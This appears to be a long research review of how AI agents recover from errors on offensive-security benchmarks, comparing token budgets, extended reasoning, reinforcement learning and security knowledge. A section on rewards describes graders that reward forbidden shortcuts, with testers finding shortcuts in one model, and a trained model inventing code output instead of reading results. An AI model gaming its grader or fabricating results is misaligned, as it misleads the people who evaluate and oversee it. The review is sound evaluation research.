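If agents learn from their failures, one long run should do better than several short ones of the same total size, so comparing the two indirectly tests repair. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) made this comparison with Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks. With 1,000 tokens, writing several independent answers and keeping the best passed 80.0% of tasks, while revising one answer after feedback passed 57.8%. With 5,000 tokens, revision passed 93.3% and independent answers 77.8%. Revision seems to need a minimum number of tokens before it does better than independent answers.

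At much larger budgets, the advantage of longer runs over fresh sessions can reverse. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on budgets of 100,000 to 100 million tokens and scored their solutions with Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. Running fresh sessions and keeping the best result gains exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, because the best of ten equally good attempts beats a single further attempt at odds of ten to one. The agents kept improving throughout their runs, but past a certain point they gained less than 400 points per tenfold increase, so fresh sessions became the better use of tokens.

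Starting afresh also has limits. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* that on long tasks, including exploit development, more independent attempts soon stop helping. Ten teams of ten collaborating agents beat 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks.

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained less than older ones from splitting the tokens among ten runs. On TerminalBench, Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. Newer models may have gained less because they are better at repairing mistakes within a run, or because they need fewer second chances. The researchers did not make this comparison on the security tasks.

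### Repair, search or luck

A success late in a run can come about in several ways, which leave different traces in the transcript.

| Explanation of a late success | What the transcript would show |
|---|---|
| Repair | An error, then evidence of its cause, then a changed action that reaches the same sub-goal |
| Wider search | Several routes tried in turn, with little sign that one failure shaped the next choice |
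| Luck | The same approach repeated with small variations until one of them works |
| A long task | Steady progress with few failed steps |

Token counts can rule out pure luck without anyone reading the transcripts. If every million tokens gave an agent the same small chance of solving a task, the slowest one in 20 successes would take nearly 60 times as many tokens as the fastest one in 20. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for success on each task varies within a narrow range on a logarithmic scale, and concluded that a longer run is not equivalent to more attempts. They model progress as a random walk, a process that moves forward or back by chance. The walk's average speed depends on how often the agent suffers setbacks and how quickly it makes up for them, so, like the final score, it combines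 the effects of first errors and repairs.

AISI's largest published study of security transcripts covers 6,390 runs by nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025, all of which predate the models that use large budgets well. Most runs shorter than 100 messages succeeded, and most of the others continued for up to 800 messages. According to AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, several agents often gave up on difficult tasks, writing in about 30% of their messages that, in effect, the task could not be solved.

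The two newest models almost never wrote such messages, which may help explain why later models can use a larger budget. However, one of the two switched back and forth between approaches, so greater persistence did not always mean better recovery. Run length can also mislead, since about 30% of one model's transcripts ran to around 800 messages, nearly all of them refusals to do the task. AISI named error correction as a skill that future transcript studies could track.

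*Reveree* (2026) tested persistence more directly, on agents that work out what a program does without its source code. It raised the limits on failed runs, including the budget, the number of rounds and the point at which an agent could give up. The runs that still failed either used up the larger allowance or hit the next limit. On one set of tasks, solved and unsolved runs were similar until the agent had to identify the program's algorithm, which 76% of the solved runs and 46% of the unsolved ones did. The agents that got no further were held back by not understanding the program, which more time does not necessarily fix.

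Neither the joint study nor the paper by McFadyen and colleagues sorts late successes by cause, though methods for doing so exist. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* presents a protocol for tracing errors through a run and applies it to 95 failed runs outside security. In 31% of them, something flagged that the run had gone off course, but no response corrected it. CAISI, AISI and other testers have described how to build and check tools that search transcripts automatically, with examples in Inspect Scout, an open-source framework.

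To go further than reading transcripts, a tester could save the state of a cyber range just after a failed step and run the agent from there many times, half with its full record and half with the failed steps deleted. If the agent finished more often with the full record, it would be learning from its failures. If the two groups did equally well, the extra tokens would be helping by allowing more attempts.

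## Extended reasoning: comparisons with thinking on and off

A larger token budget gives an agent more attempts at a failed step. Extended reasoning, or thinking, might make each attempt better, because the model can reason in text between reading a result and issuing the next command. It can compare the result with the expected one, which may expose a fault that produced no error message. It can list several possible causes and choose a command that distinguishes between them. It can also recheck the assumptions behind earlier steps, or decide whether to retry the same route or switch to another.

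A model may also use the extra text to restate its plan or argue for a false belief. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, used a language model to mark passages that repeated known information or did not advance the task. Cutting these passages during runs removed 41–46% of an agent's reasoning on software repair and general tool-use tasks, with little effect on its results.

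The rest of the reasoning seems to influence what an agent does. At a sample of turns, Zeng and colleagues had the agent choose its next action 16 times with its earlier reasoning in the record and 16 times without it. Deleting all the earlier reasoning significantly changed the agent's choices in 25.0% of turns on the software tasks and 37.9% on the tool-use tasks, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Deleting only the marked passages did so in 3.0% and 10.5% of turns. The experiment does not show whether the actions got worse.

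Some models, called hybrid reasoning models, can run with thinking on or off. Running one of them both ways on the same tasks is the cleanest test of thinking, because its security knowledge and training stay the same. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one changes the training too, and that may explain the difference by itself. The on-off test is narrower, however, and could understate how much the reasoning training contributed, because the model may keep some habits of checking its work when thinking is off.

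A model with thinking off can still reason in its visible messages. The scaffold in the Shanghai test prompts the agent to form a hypothesis or sub-goal before each command in both modes, so the test compares more reasoning with less rather than with none.

### The Shanghai pairs

Shanghai AI Lab ran three hybrid models in both modes on the 40 Cybench tasks, with one run per task and at most 30 messages.

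| Model | Tasks solved with thinking | Tasks solved without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8b | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen-3-32b | 7 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9 | 8 |

Two more comparisons pair a reasoning model with an ordinary one. QwQ-32b is paired with Qwen-2.5, the model it was built on, and DeepSeek-R1 is paired with DeepSeek-V3. The models in each pair differ in their training as well as in their use of extended reasoning.

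| Reasoning model | Tasks solved | Ordinary model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32b | 4 | Qwen-2.5-32b | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | DeepSeek-V3 | 4 |

The reasoning side did better in every comparison, and the laboratory concludes that reasoning makes agents better at these tasks. But the counts are small. If the two tasks Qwen-3-32b solved without thinking were among the seven it solved with thinking, its result changed on five tasks, always in favor of thinking. If thinking made no difference, five changes would all go the same way about once in 16 tries. If the two sets of solved tasks overlapped less, the evidence would be weaker still. The three hybrid models together solved 18 tasks with thinking and 10 without, in 120 runs each, and Qwen-3-32b accounts for five of the eight extra solves.

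The message limit also favoured thinking, because a command used one message whether the model wrote 50 or 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it. Without the limit, a run with thinking off could have used the same number of tokens to issue more commands.

The laboratory's harder security test, PACEBench, gave agents up to 150 steps and five attempts at each of 15 scenarios. Nine scenarios involve a single known vulnerability, and the others add several machines, a chain of steps or a firewall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41.7 out of 100 with thinking on and with it off. Qwen-3-32b scored 10.0 with thinking and zero without it. Qwen-3-8b scored zero in both modes, and QwQ-32b and Qwen-2.5-32b also scored zero. DeepSeek-R1 scored 13.3 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 6.7.

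The laboratory's scores do not support its claim that models with reasoning "consistently" pose a higher risk in this test. One model got the top score with thinking both on and off, and one of the reasoning models scored zero. No agent with thinking on completed the linked chain. Qwen-3-32b, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 completed its early stages, then failed to use what they had learned from the first machine or lost track of the overall goal.

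In the laboratory's tests of general ability, thinking at least doubled the scores of all three hybrid models on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. It made much less difference on GAIA, whose questions require an agent to browse the web and handle files over many steps.

| Model | AIME without thinking | AIME with thinking | GAIA without thinking | GAIA with thinking |
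|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8b | 20.0% | 56.7% | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen-3-32b | 33.3% | 76.7% | 33.9% | 26.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.0% | 60.0% | 56.4% | 60.0% |

An AIME problem includes all the information needed to solve it, so a model can find the answer by thinking alone. In GAIA tasks and intrusions, the model has to get missing information from outside. But some capture-the-flag tasks, particularly those in cryptography, are closer to AIME.

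### Where o1 gained

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (December 2024) tested the reasoning model o1 on Cybench. US AISI again gave each model ten attempts at each task, and o1 solved 45% of the tasks at least once, against 35% for the best comparison model. Its clearest gain was in cryptography, where it solved three tasks that no other model did. It also solved every task that any other model solved.

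According to the full report by US AISI and UK AISI, o1 solved one of the three extra tasks in all ten attempts, another in three and the last in one. The task it always solved, Permuted, had taken the fastest human team 42 minutes, and the four comparison models failed it in all 40 of their attempts. In the Shanghai test seven months later, only o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, solved Permuted. Since o1 succeeded every time and the comparison models never did, it most likely worked out something they could not. In the chain model, that is a higher first-attempt success (p), and it is little evidence about recovery (r).

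Another US AISI result is consistent with better recovery. With few messages, o1 did no better than the most efficient comparison model, but it kept solving tasks at message counts where the others had largely levelled off. Either longer tasks or more successful repairs could produce this pattern. The version of o1 tested had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so the testers adjusted the prompts and added simple error-recovery mechanisms to the scaffold. Some of the recoveries in its runs may therefore be due to the scaffold rather than the model.

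Averaged over all attempts, the reasoning model o1 succeeded 34.5% of the time, compared with 29.8% for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model. The earlier reasoning model o1-preview had no advantage over the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 25.8% against 26.2%. The standard error on each figure was 6 to 7 percentage points.

On UK AISI's own tasks, o1 did slightly worse than the upgraded Claude. At apprentice level, o1 solved 36% of tasks and Claude 46%, although the full report's opening summary gives 46% for both. The same Claude model had scored 36% at that level in the previous joint test a month earlier, so its score rose by 10 percentage points between tests, the same as the gap between the two models.

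A single run per task can also miss tasks that a model is able to solve. In an average pass through the 40 tasks, o1 solved about 14, but over ten passes it solved 18 at least once. The one-task gain of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the Shanghai test could easily be due to variation between runs.

### Injected faults and matched pairs

Neither the Shanghai test nor the o1 test counted failed steps. Kraishan did, in the fault-injection experiment on everyday tool use. It included three pairs of models, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary model from the same family: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking and ordinary versions of Qwen3. Each matched pair of trials had the same task and injected fault. The table gives the reasoning model's rate minus the ordinary model's, in percentage points.

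| Family | Noticed the fault | Changed its next action | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | −6.2 | +4.3 | −1.9 |
| DeepSeek | −4.0 | +8.7 | −3.2 |
| Qwen | −16.6 | +17.8 | −2.5 |
| All 450 pairs | −9.3 | +10.4 | −2.4 |

The reasoning models noticed fewer faults, changed course more often and recovered no better. The pooled differences in noticing and in changing course are unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% interval for recovery runs from 9.3 points worse to 4.5 points better, so a modest effect in either direction is possible. Qwen was the only model family with clear results on its own. The Claude pair, the closest to a test of thinking on and off, showed small differences, and the difference in noticing disappeared under a different statistical model.

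Changing course more often did not help. Each fault occurred only once and later calls worked normally, so a simple retry was enough for many faults. Noticing the fault did not help much either. Agents recovered in 55.6% of trials when they treated the result as a problem and in 55.7% when they did not. Among trials with the same type of fault, agents that noticed it recovered more often, but the link weakened once Kraishan also allowed for differences between models.

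The deficit in noticing may come partly from how Kraishan measured it. A language model judged each case from the tool call, its result and what the agent said next, so an agent that noticed a fault without mentioning it counted as having missed it. A reasoning model may notice a fault in its thinking and then issue a better command without comment. If the judge did not see the thinking, that would produce this combination of less recorded noticing and more changes of course. Some developers also hide the thinking from outside testers. Zeng and colleagues could read all of Kimi-K3's reasoning, but only a summary of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and none of the Claude models'.

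DeepSeek-R1 had a separate handicap because it wrote tool calls as ordinary text, which the software never ran, in an average of nearly two turns per trial.

The experiment provides little evidence on whether thinking helps an agent get past a hard obstacle on a cyber range. The injected faults were mostly easy to get past and had no hidden cause to find, whereas thinking can help more when the agent must work out why something failed. The reasoning models also had only 2,048 tokens for thinking, and all agents could make at most 15 tool calls.

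Its result on noticing is more worrying for security work. If reasoning models accept plausible wrong results more readily, they would be more likely to trust an incomplete scan and plan a long route based on it. Telling the model to be careful may not help. When Kraishan also instructed the Claude pair to check every result, noticing rose by 0.6 points with thinking off and 2.5 points with it on, but neither increase was distinguishable from no change.

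### Corrections that use up the step limit

A limit on steps can hide recoveries, as in a study of smartphone agents. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?*, had o4-mini and GPT-4o each attempt 75 everyday Android phone tasks, such as setting a timer or sending a message. Each model tried every task twice, once with a text description of the screen and once with a screenshot as well. A module in the scaffold checked whether each step had worked and, if not, started a routine to back out of it.

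The researchers saw o4-mini correct itself by backtracking far more often than GPT-4o, which tended to persist with its errors. Yet o4-mini completed only 47 of its 150 runs and GPT-4o 44. The scaffold stopped every run after ten steps, and each correction used some of them. For example, if a task needs seven correct actions and each correction takes two extra steps, one to back out and one to try again, an agent that makes one mistake finishes in nine steps, but an agent that makes two needs eleven and fails.

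Ten of o4-mini's failed runs ended at the limit, compared with none or one for GPT-4o (the paper's text and table differ). If all ten had succeeded, o4-mini would have completed 57 runs, or 38%. That is an upper bound, because the category also includes runs that looped or made slow progress without errors. In about 40% of all runs, the agent failed because of the phone's interface, whichever model it used, usually because the software could not read what was on the screen.

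Zhang and colleagues also found that o4-mini chose the wrong action less often. Such mistakes caused 17 of GPT-4o's failures and 10 of o4-mini's. The reasoning model seems to have made fewer errors and repaired more of them. But the two models differ in many ways besides thinking, and each attempted every task only once in each condition.

The same effect may have reduced the reasoning models' scores in Kraishan's experiment, where 27% of all trials ended at the limit of 15 calls. A fair comparison of thinking on and off therefore needs a high limit on steps.

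### Different levels of effort

Many recent models let the user set how much the model thinks, from low effort to high. This allows a finer comparison than on and off, again within a single model. OpenAI's effort curves for its GPT-5.6 models make this comparison, but they cannot show whether an improvement comes from fewer errors or better recovery.

*SWE-Test* (2026) comes closer to separating the two. It tests whether a model can find a software flaw by working out an input that triggers it. The researchers ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code at three levels of effort, with 60 trials at each. The agent received feedback on its attempts in only one of two conditions.

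| Effort | Passes with feedback | Passes without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| Medium | 17 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| High | 23 of 60 | 11 of 60 |

An agent that gets no feedback has nothing to correct, as in XBOW's test without a live website. Raising effort from low to high added eight passes with feedback and seven without, so much of the gain from thinking seems to have come from better first attempts rather than better repair.

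The samples are too small to settle the question. Even if the trials were independent, the margin of error on the difference between those two gains is about 20 percentage points, enough to hide a moderate effect on repair. Failures to construct a working input do hint at such an effect, since they fell from 32 at low effort to 23 at high effort with feedback, but only from 30 to 26 without it. The researchers advise caution because medium effort did slightly worse than low effort without feedback.

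Outside security, *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) gives the strongest evidence that thinking helps an agent cope with disruption. Agents worked through episodes of five tasks each, and in some episodes the tools changed partway through. Raising the effort of Gemini 3.1 Pro from low to high increased its completion rate from 55% to 100% with stable tools, and from 10% to 90% with changing tools. Changing the tools therefore lowered the completion rate by 45 points at low effort but by only 10 at high effort. Each figure is based on 20 episodes, but the rise from 2 completed episodes to 18 with changing tools is too large to be luck.

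The agent's method of recovery was less impressive. The benchmark offers a more efficient way to recover than searching through the tools again, but the results do not show that more thinking led the agent to find it. More thinking did reduce the number of failed searches. When the tools changed, Gemini used about 3,300 to 3,400 tokens at every level of effort, possibly because longer reasoning prevented wasted actions.

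More thinking did little to make agents doubt the claims in their instructions. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave agents reports of software bugs that did not exist, so the right response was to change nothing. At four levels of effort, from low to extra high, GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 61.5%, 63.3%, 64.3% and 65.8% of cases, a rise smaller than the margin of error of about 7 points. Changing the prompt had a larger effect, and the researchers conclude that agents need to be told that doing nothing is acceptable.

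Capture-the-flag instructions have the opposite effect, because they tell the agent that a flag exists and ask it to find one. The GPT-5.4 mini results give little reason to expect that more thinking would have stopped the model that kept trying AISI's unsolvable task.

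## Reinforcement learning on tasks with tools

Switching thinking on or off doesn't change a model's training, which may be the source of some habits that matter after a failed step, such as reading an error before acting on it. Imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to reproduce recorded runs action by action. In agentic reinforcement learning, the model produces its own runs, and training makes the actions in the successful ones more likely.

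### How rewarding the outcome could teach recovery

Many recent experiments use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and a checker scores each attempt. Training then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. For example, suppose a model captures the flag in two of eight attempts, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25.

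This procedure doesn't specifically target recoveries, but on a long task most successful runs contain one. In the chain model with p = 0.9 and r = 0.5, 82% of the runs that complete 32 steps include at least one repaired failure, compared with 19% of those that complete four. Training on long tasks should therefore reinforce repairs more often, though it also reinforces getting steps right the first time. With these values, raising p by one percentage point raises the chance of passing a step by 0.5 points, while the same increase in r raises it by only 0.1. Training could improve scores mainly by preventing errors, even if it also teaches some recovery.

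GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt scores the same. With groups of eight, a model that solves a task 1% of the time will fail every attempt in 92% of groups. In the 32-step chain with p = 0.9, an agent that never recovers would fail every attempt in about 76% of groups, compared with 18% for an agent that repairs half its failed steps. A model may therefore need some ability to recover before training on long tasks can improve it further.

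Imitation does not have this problem, but it has others. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), a study of agents that learn to gain administrator rights on a Linux machine, lists recovery from dead ends among the things a reliable agent must do. It argues that recorded runs leave a model unprepared for situations its teacher never encountered, so it starts with imitation and then lets the model learn from its own attempts, with verified administrator access as the main reward. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026), on detecting flaws in code, adds that copying a teacher does not push a model to investigate more efficiently than its teacher.

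### Rewards that teach the wrong lesson

A grader that checks only the flag gives a forbidden shortcut the same reward as a genuine repair. If seven of eight attempts follow the rules and fail, and one succeeds by a shortcut, the shortcut scores 0.875 above the average reward and each failure scores 0.125 below it. Training of this kind may be one source of the shortcuts that testers found in GPT-5.6 Sol.

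Checkers can also score genuine work incorrectly. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes training agents to reproduce known software flaws. The agent must construct an input that triggers a particular flaw, but a complex program can crash in dozens of other ways. CyberGym, a test of the same skill, accepts an input if it crashes the flawed version of a program and not the patched one. An incomplete patch makes this check reject correct inputs, and unrelated changes between the two versions can reverse the result. Training would then discourage some sound corrections by the agent and reinforce some accidental crashes.

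The same concern shaped ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test that AISI and OpenAI have used. According to *ExploitBench* (2026), developers increasingly use such tests to supply training rewards as well as to measure models. The ExploitBench grader gives credit only if an exploit works in all three randomised rounds. If a developer trains a model on tasks like those in a test, a higher score on that test is weaker evidence of how the model will cope with unfamiliar failures.

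Rewarding a run for its outcome can reinforce bad steps even when the outcome is judged accurately, because a successful run may contain useless or mistaken actions. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on software tasks and rewarded only the outcome. The model's score rose for 15 training steps, then fell back to roughly its starting level by step 20. A version also rewarded for verified intermediate steps improved throughout all 30 training steps. The paper hypothesizes that the outcome reward had strengthened faulty steps.

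*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a more direct way to discourage repeated mistakes. Its developers score each turn of a run for the accuracy of its tool calls and the information it gains, and they penalise recurring errors. They also track the rate of errors per turn separately from the task score, which comes closer to measuring p than a solve rate does. Like several other teams, they trained their small model on relatively easy tasks with short runs, which improved it more than hard or long tasks did. The chain model implies that such tasks offer few repairs to learn from.

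### Reinforcement learning on cryptographic puzzles

Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025), in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, before and after reinforcement learning on security puzzles. They wrote software that generates puzzles from 50 kinds of cryptographic weakness and used it to produce 5,000 for training. They kept 50 others, checked by hand, for testing. In each of about 250 training steps, the model made eight attempts at each of four puzzles and could run Python code up to four times per attempt.

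The model earned 1 point for a correct flag, 0.5 for code that ran without error, 0.2 for a valid request to run code and 0.1 for a correctly formatted answer, so it could earn 0.8 points without solving the puzzle. On harder puzzles, correct flags were so rare that the model optimized for the smaller rewards instead, so the researchers trained it only on easy ones.

The model also tended to write valid code and then invent its output instead of waiting for the result. The researchers penalised this, along with flags the model announced before doing any work. These penalties matter for recovery because an agent that invents its results never sees a failure it could repair.

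After training, the model solved 88–90% of the test puzzles in at least one of eight attempts. Its score before training is 10% in the results tables but 35% in the introduction. The 35% may be the fairer baseline, since the scores after training cover only easy puzzles and the 10% appears to cover all 50. Even the most consistent of the three trained versions solved only 24% of the puzzles in five or more of its eight attempts.

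During training, the share of code that ran without error rose from about 39% to 56%, mostly in the first 30 steps. The share of attempts that found the flag rose more gradually, from 10% to 30%. The first change suggests that the model made fewer errors, but neither figure measures how often it fixed its code after an error. The model could run code at most four times per attempt, which left little room for such fixes.

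The gains carried over only partly to other tasks. On 120 puzzles from picoCTF, the two versions trained with hints solved 18% in at least one of eight attempts, up from 7% or 10% (the paper's table and text differ). The version trained without hints solved 8%. Most of these puzzles came with files that the agent could not process well, so the results may understate what the agent had learned.

### Imitation of recorded runs

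Two projects from a group at Amazon and Monash University trained models by imitation, without reward. For *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) had no working copies of most old competition tasks, so they simulated them from 6,188 of competitors' published solutions. One copy of the model DeepSeek-V3 played the competitor and another played the computer's command line. The second copy knew the solution and could give small hints when the competitor got stuck. The researchers also instructed the competitor to make mistakes on purpose. They kept only runs that found the correct flag and trained the models on 9,464 of them.

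Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, replaced the simulation with 658 working tasks and trained on just 486 successful runs by DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder. Both this project and *Cyber-Zero* used Qwen3 models of three sizes and tested them on the same 323 capture-the-flag tasks, including the 40 from Cybench. *Cyber-Zero* also counted the runs that got stuck in a loop, defined as the agent repeating the same action three times in a row.

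| Qwen3 model | Solved before training | Solved after Cyber-Zero | Solved after CTF-Dojo | Stuck in a loop before training | Stuck in a loop after Cyber-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 13.3% | 23.2% | 18.9% | 46.4% | 19.2% |
| 14 billion | 20.1% | 29.1% | 25.7% | 22.5% | 10.6% |
| 32 billion | 22.0% | 33.4% | 31.9% | 17.4% | 7.4% |

Cyber-Zero training more than halved the looping rate at every model size. The looping rate is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring recovery, but it covers only one way of failing to recover. An agent that keeps making small changes to a hopeless command does not count as looping. The rate also covers only runs that finished within 40 turns and the context window, so the figures before and after training may describe different sets of tasks.

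A further experiment suggests that the mistakes in the recorded runs were useful. The researchers had a model write entire runs in one pass, which produced shorter, more direct runs with few errors. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on these runs raised its looping rate on Cybench from 51.6% before training to 81.6%, and reduced the share of tasks it solved from 5% to zero. After training on the original runs, its looping rate was 22.9% and it solved 10% of tasks. The examples of errors and repairs may explain the difference, although the one-pass runs were also shorter and may have been less realistic in other ways.

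Imitation reduced looping without any reward, so reinforcement learning is not the only kind of training that could improve recovery. Size alone also had a large effect. Without Cyber-Zero training, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 22.0% of tasks and looped in 17.4% of runs, almost the same as the 8-billion-parameter model with it. If a new frontier model is both larger and trained differently from the last one, a lower looping rate could be due to either change or both.

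### Later experiments on security tasks

*Pentest-R1* (2025) combines the two methods in an 8-billion-parameter model. The model solved 24.2% of the tasks in AutoPenBench, a penetration-testing benchmark, compared with 21.2% for GPT-4o. It also solved 15.0% of Cybench without hints. *Pentest-R1* describes this result as on par with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the same Claude model solved 30.0% of Cybench in the CTF-Dojo comparison, which used a different scaffold.

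*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that the model did substantially worse when its developers trained it only by imitation, without reinforcement learning in live environments. The survey concludes that rewards from the environment lead agents to attack sequences missing from human demonstrations. The comparison is good evidence that reinforcement learning helped, but weaker evidence that it helped more than an equal amount of further imitation would have. A drop in the solve rate also does not show whether the agent made more errors or repaired fewer.

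Several 2026 projects apply reinforcement learning to other parts of security work. *Pen-Strategist* (2026) uses it to improve how a reasoning model forms a strategy for a penetration test. *Antares* trains small models for the defensive task of locating flaws in large bodies of code over many turns. *Mastermind* (2026) trains a model to propose strategies for reproducing flaws, while a second model carries them out. The reward gives partial credit for milestones, so a group of failed attempts can still provide a training signal. Because the second model is not trained, its skill at repairing a command stays the same, and any improvement would have to come from better strategies.

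### Developers' statements and AISI's suggestion

Developers of large open-weight models have used agentic reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. According to *Antares* (2026), Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M2 all have hundreds of billions of parameters and learned from agent runs in real and synthetic environments. AISI's 2026 tests included the later models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

Xiaomi chose reproducing known flaws as its security task because OSS-Fuzz, a source of confirmed software bugs, supplies tens of thousands of examples, far more than exist for other security tasks. CyberGym gives agents only the source code, but *MiMo-V2.6* favours giving them the compiled program as well, so that they can run it, see why an attempt failed and adjust the next one. Training can then reward corrections based on feedback, which an agent with only the source code cannot make.

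Training aimed directly at security is one possible reason for the gains. Another is that offensive skill is a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI raised this possibility in its evaluation of GPT-5.5, writing that if it is true, further increases could follow quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* omits the "if" and presents the by-product explanation as AISI's view of a trend. The conditional version is the safer reading, and it is compatible with developers like Xiaomi also training on security tasks.

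*Cyber-Zero* includes a small test of whether coding skill transfers to security. SWE-agent-LM, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder trained further on software engineering, solved 12.7% of the capture-the-flag tasks at 32 billion parameters, compared with 23.2% for a Qwen2.5 model without that training. After Cyber-Zero training, the two models solved 26.3% and 27.9%, respectively. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that software skills do not transfer to security. But the smaller SWE-agent-LM failed to follow instructions, which they attribute to severe overfitting. Narrow training of a small model may therefore not predict the effects of broad training on a frontier model, where general habits such as checking results might transfer better.

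### Whether agentic training explains the gains

The timing fits the rapid growth in time horizons AISI has measured since late 2024. But reasoning models appeared then too, so the dates cannot separate the effect of extended reasoning from that of training with tools. Models also changed in size and training data. AISI and Irregular's published comparisons are between finished models, which may differ in all of these respects.

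Comparing the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview comes closer to isolating the effect of training, because checkpoints of the same model usually share their size and much of their early training. The newer checkpoint did better on both of AISI's ranges, and later training plausibly caused any real improvement. But that training may not have been agentic reinforcement learning.

GLM-5.2 stalled partway through The Last Ones. If it received the same kind of agentic training as GLM-4.5, this is further evidence that such training is not enough. Its training runs may have been too short to teach recovery, or it may have lacked the skill for a particular step.

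A controlled experiment would give two copies of one base model the same amount of reinforcement learning, one on short tasks and the other on long tasks in which most successes require a repair. Testers could then inject the same faults into both copies' runs on a cyber range. If rewarding the outcome of long runs teaches recovery, the copy trained on long tasks should repair more of those faults, even if both get the same share of steps right the first time.

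## Knowledge of security

A newer model may also get further in an intrusion because it knows more about security. An agent that knows how a tool works, or what a certain kind of flaw looks like, gets more steps right at the first try, which raises p in the chain model. Knowledge can also help after a failure, which raises r. An agent that knows the usual causes of an error can work out which one applies, and an agent that knows several ways to reach a sub-goal can try another when one is blocked. On ExploitBench, for example, GPT-6 Astra failed with one flaw and then succeeded with another that it remembered.

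Knowledge of security can reduce an agent's first errors and help it repair the errors it makes, and the two effects can be equally large. An agent that succeeds at each step on the first try with probability p = 0.9, and repairs a failed step with probability r = 0.5, completes a 32-step chain 19% of the time. Completion rises to 44% if more knowledge halves either the first errors (p = 0.95) or the share of errors that go unrepaired (r = 0.75), and to 67% if it does both. Evidence that knowledge explains the gains would therefore not be evidence against better recovery, since knowledge may have improved recovery.

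### Quiz scores and solved tasks

The simplest measure of security knowledge is a quiz. Shanghai AI Lab gave its 21 model configurations four sets of security questions as well as the 40 Cybench tasks. One set, CyberMetric, has 10,000 questions based on standards, certifications, research papers and books. Another, SecEval, has more than 2,000 multiple-choice questions in nine areas, including cryptography and web security. The table shows results for some of the configurations.

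| Configuration | CyberMetric | SecEval | Cybench tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70b | 88.8% | 62.7% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-405b | 88.8% | 70.1% | 2.5% |
| Qwen-3-32b without thinking | 88.8% | 73.6% | 5.0% |
| Qwen-3-32b with thinking | 88.4% | 74.7% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.8% | 70.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 93.0% | 76.2% | 22.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.6% | 73.0% | 25.0% |

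Llama-3.1-405b and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same scores on both quizzes, yet Llama solved one task and Gemini solved eight. Qwen-3-32b solved more tasks with thinking than without it, but its CyberMetric score barely changed. The model had the same knowledge in both modes, so knowing the answers to quiz questions is not enough to solve the tasks.

Knowledge still seems to matter. Across all 21 configurations, the rank correlation between CyberMetric and Cybench scores is about 0.8. The five configurations that scored below 88% on CyberMetric solved at most 5% of Cybench tasks, and the six that scored above 90% solved at least 17.5%. The ten in between solved from 2.5% to 20%. General ability probably raises both scores, so the correlation doesn't show how much knowledge contributes.

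Quizzes also miss much of what an agent needs to know. A multiple-choice question names its topic and includes the right answer among the options, whereas an agent has to decide from raw output which fact is relevant, then write a command that suits the installed version of the tool. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) reports that models had a strong grasp of the techniques but struggled to match them to a specific scenario, especially a difficult one. The same weakness would hamper diagnosis, because an agent has to match an unexpected error to something it knows.

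*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) summarises its results as 70–89% on knowledge and 20–50% on execution. The gap between those ranges means little, because a harder quiz would have narrowed it. Comparing two models on both tests is more informative. On SecEval, alias0 scored 78% and alias1 72%, but alias0 solved 14% of the Cybench tasks and alias1 31%. Both models belong to Alias Robotics, the security company where the researchers work. The company attributes alias1's better Cybench result to stronger reasoning and planning, which is also a selling point for the model.

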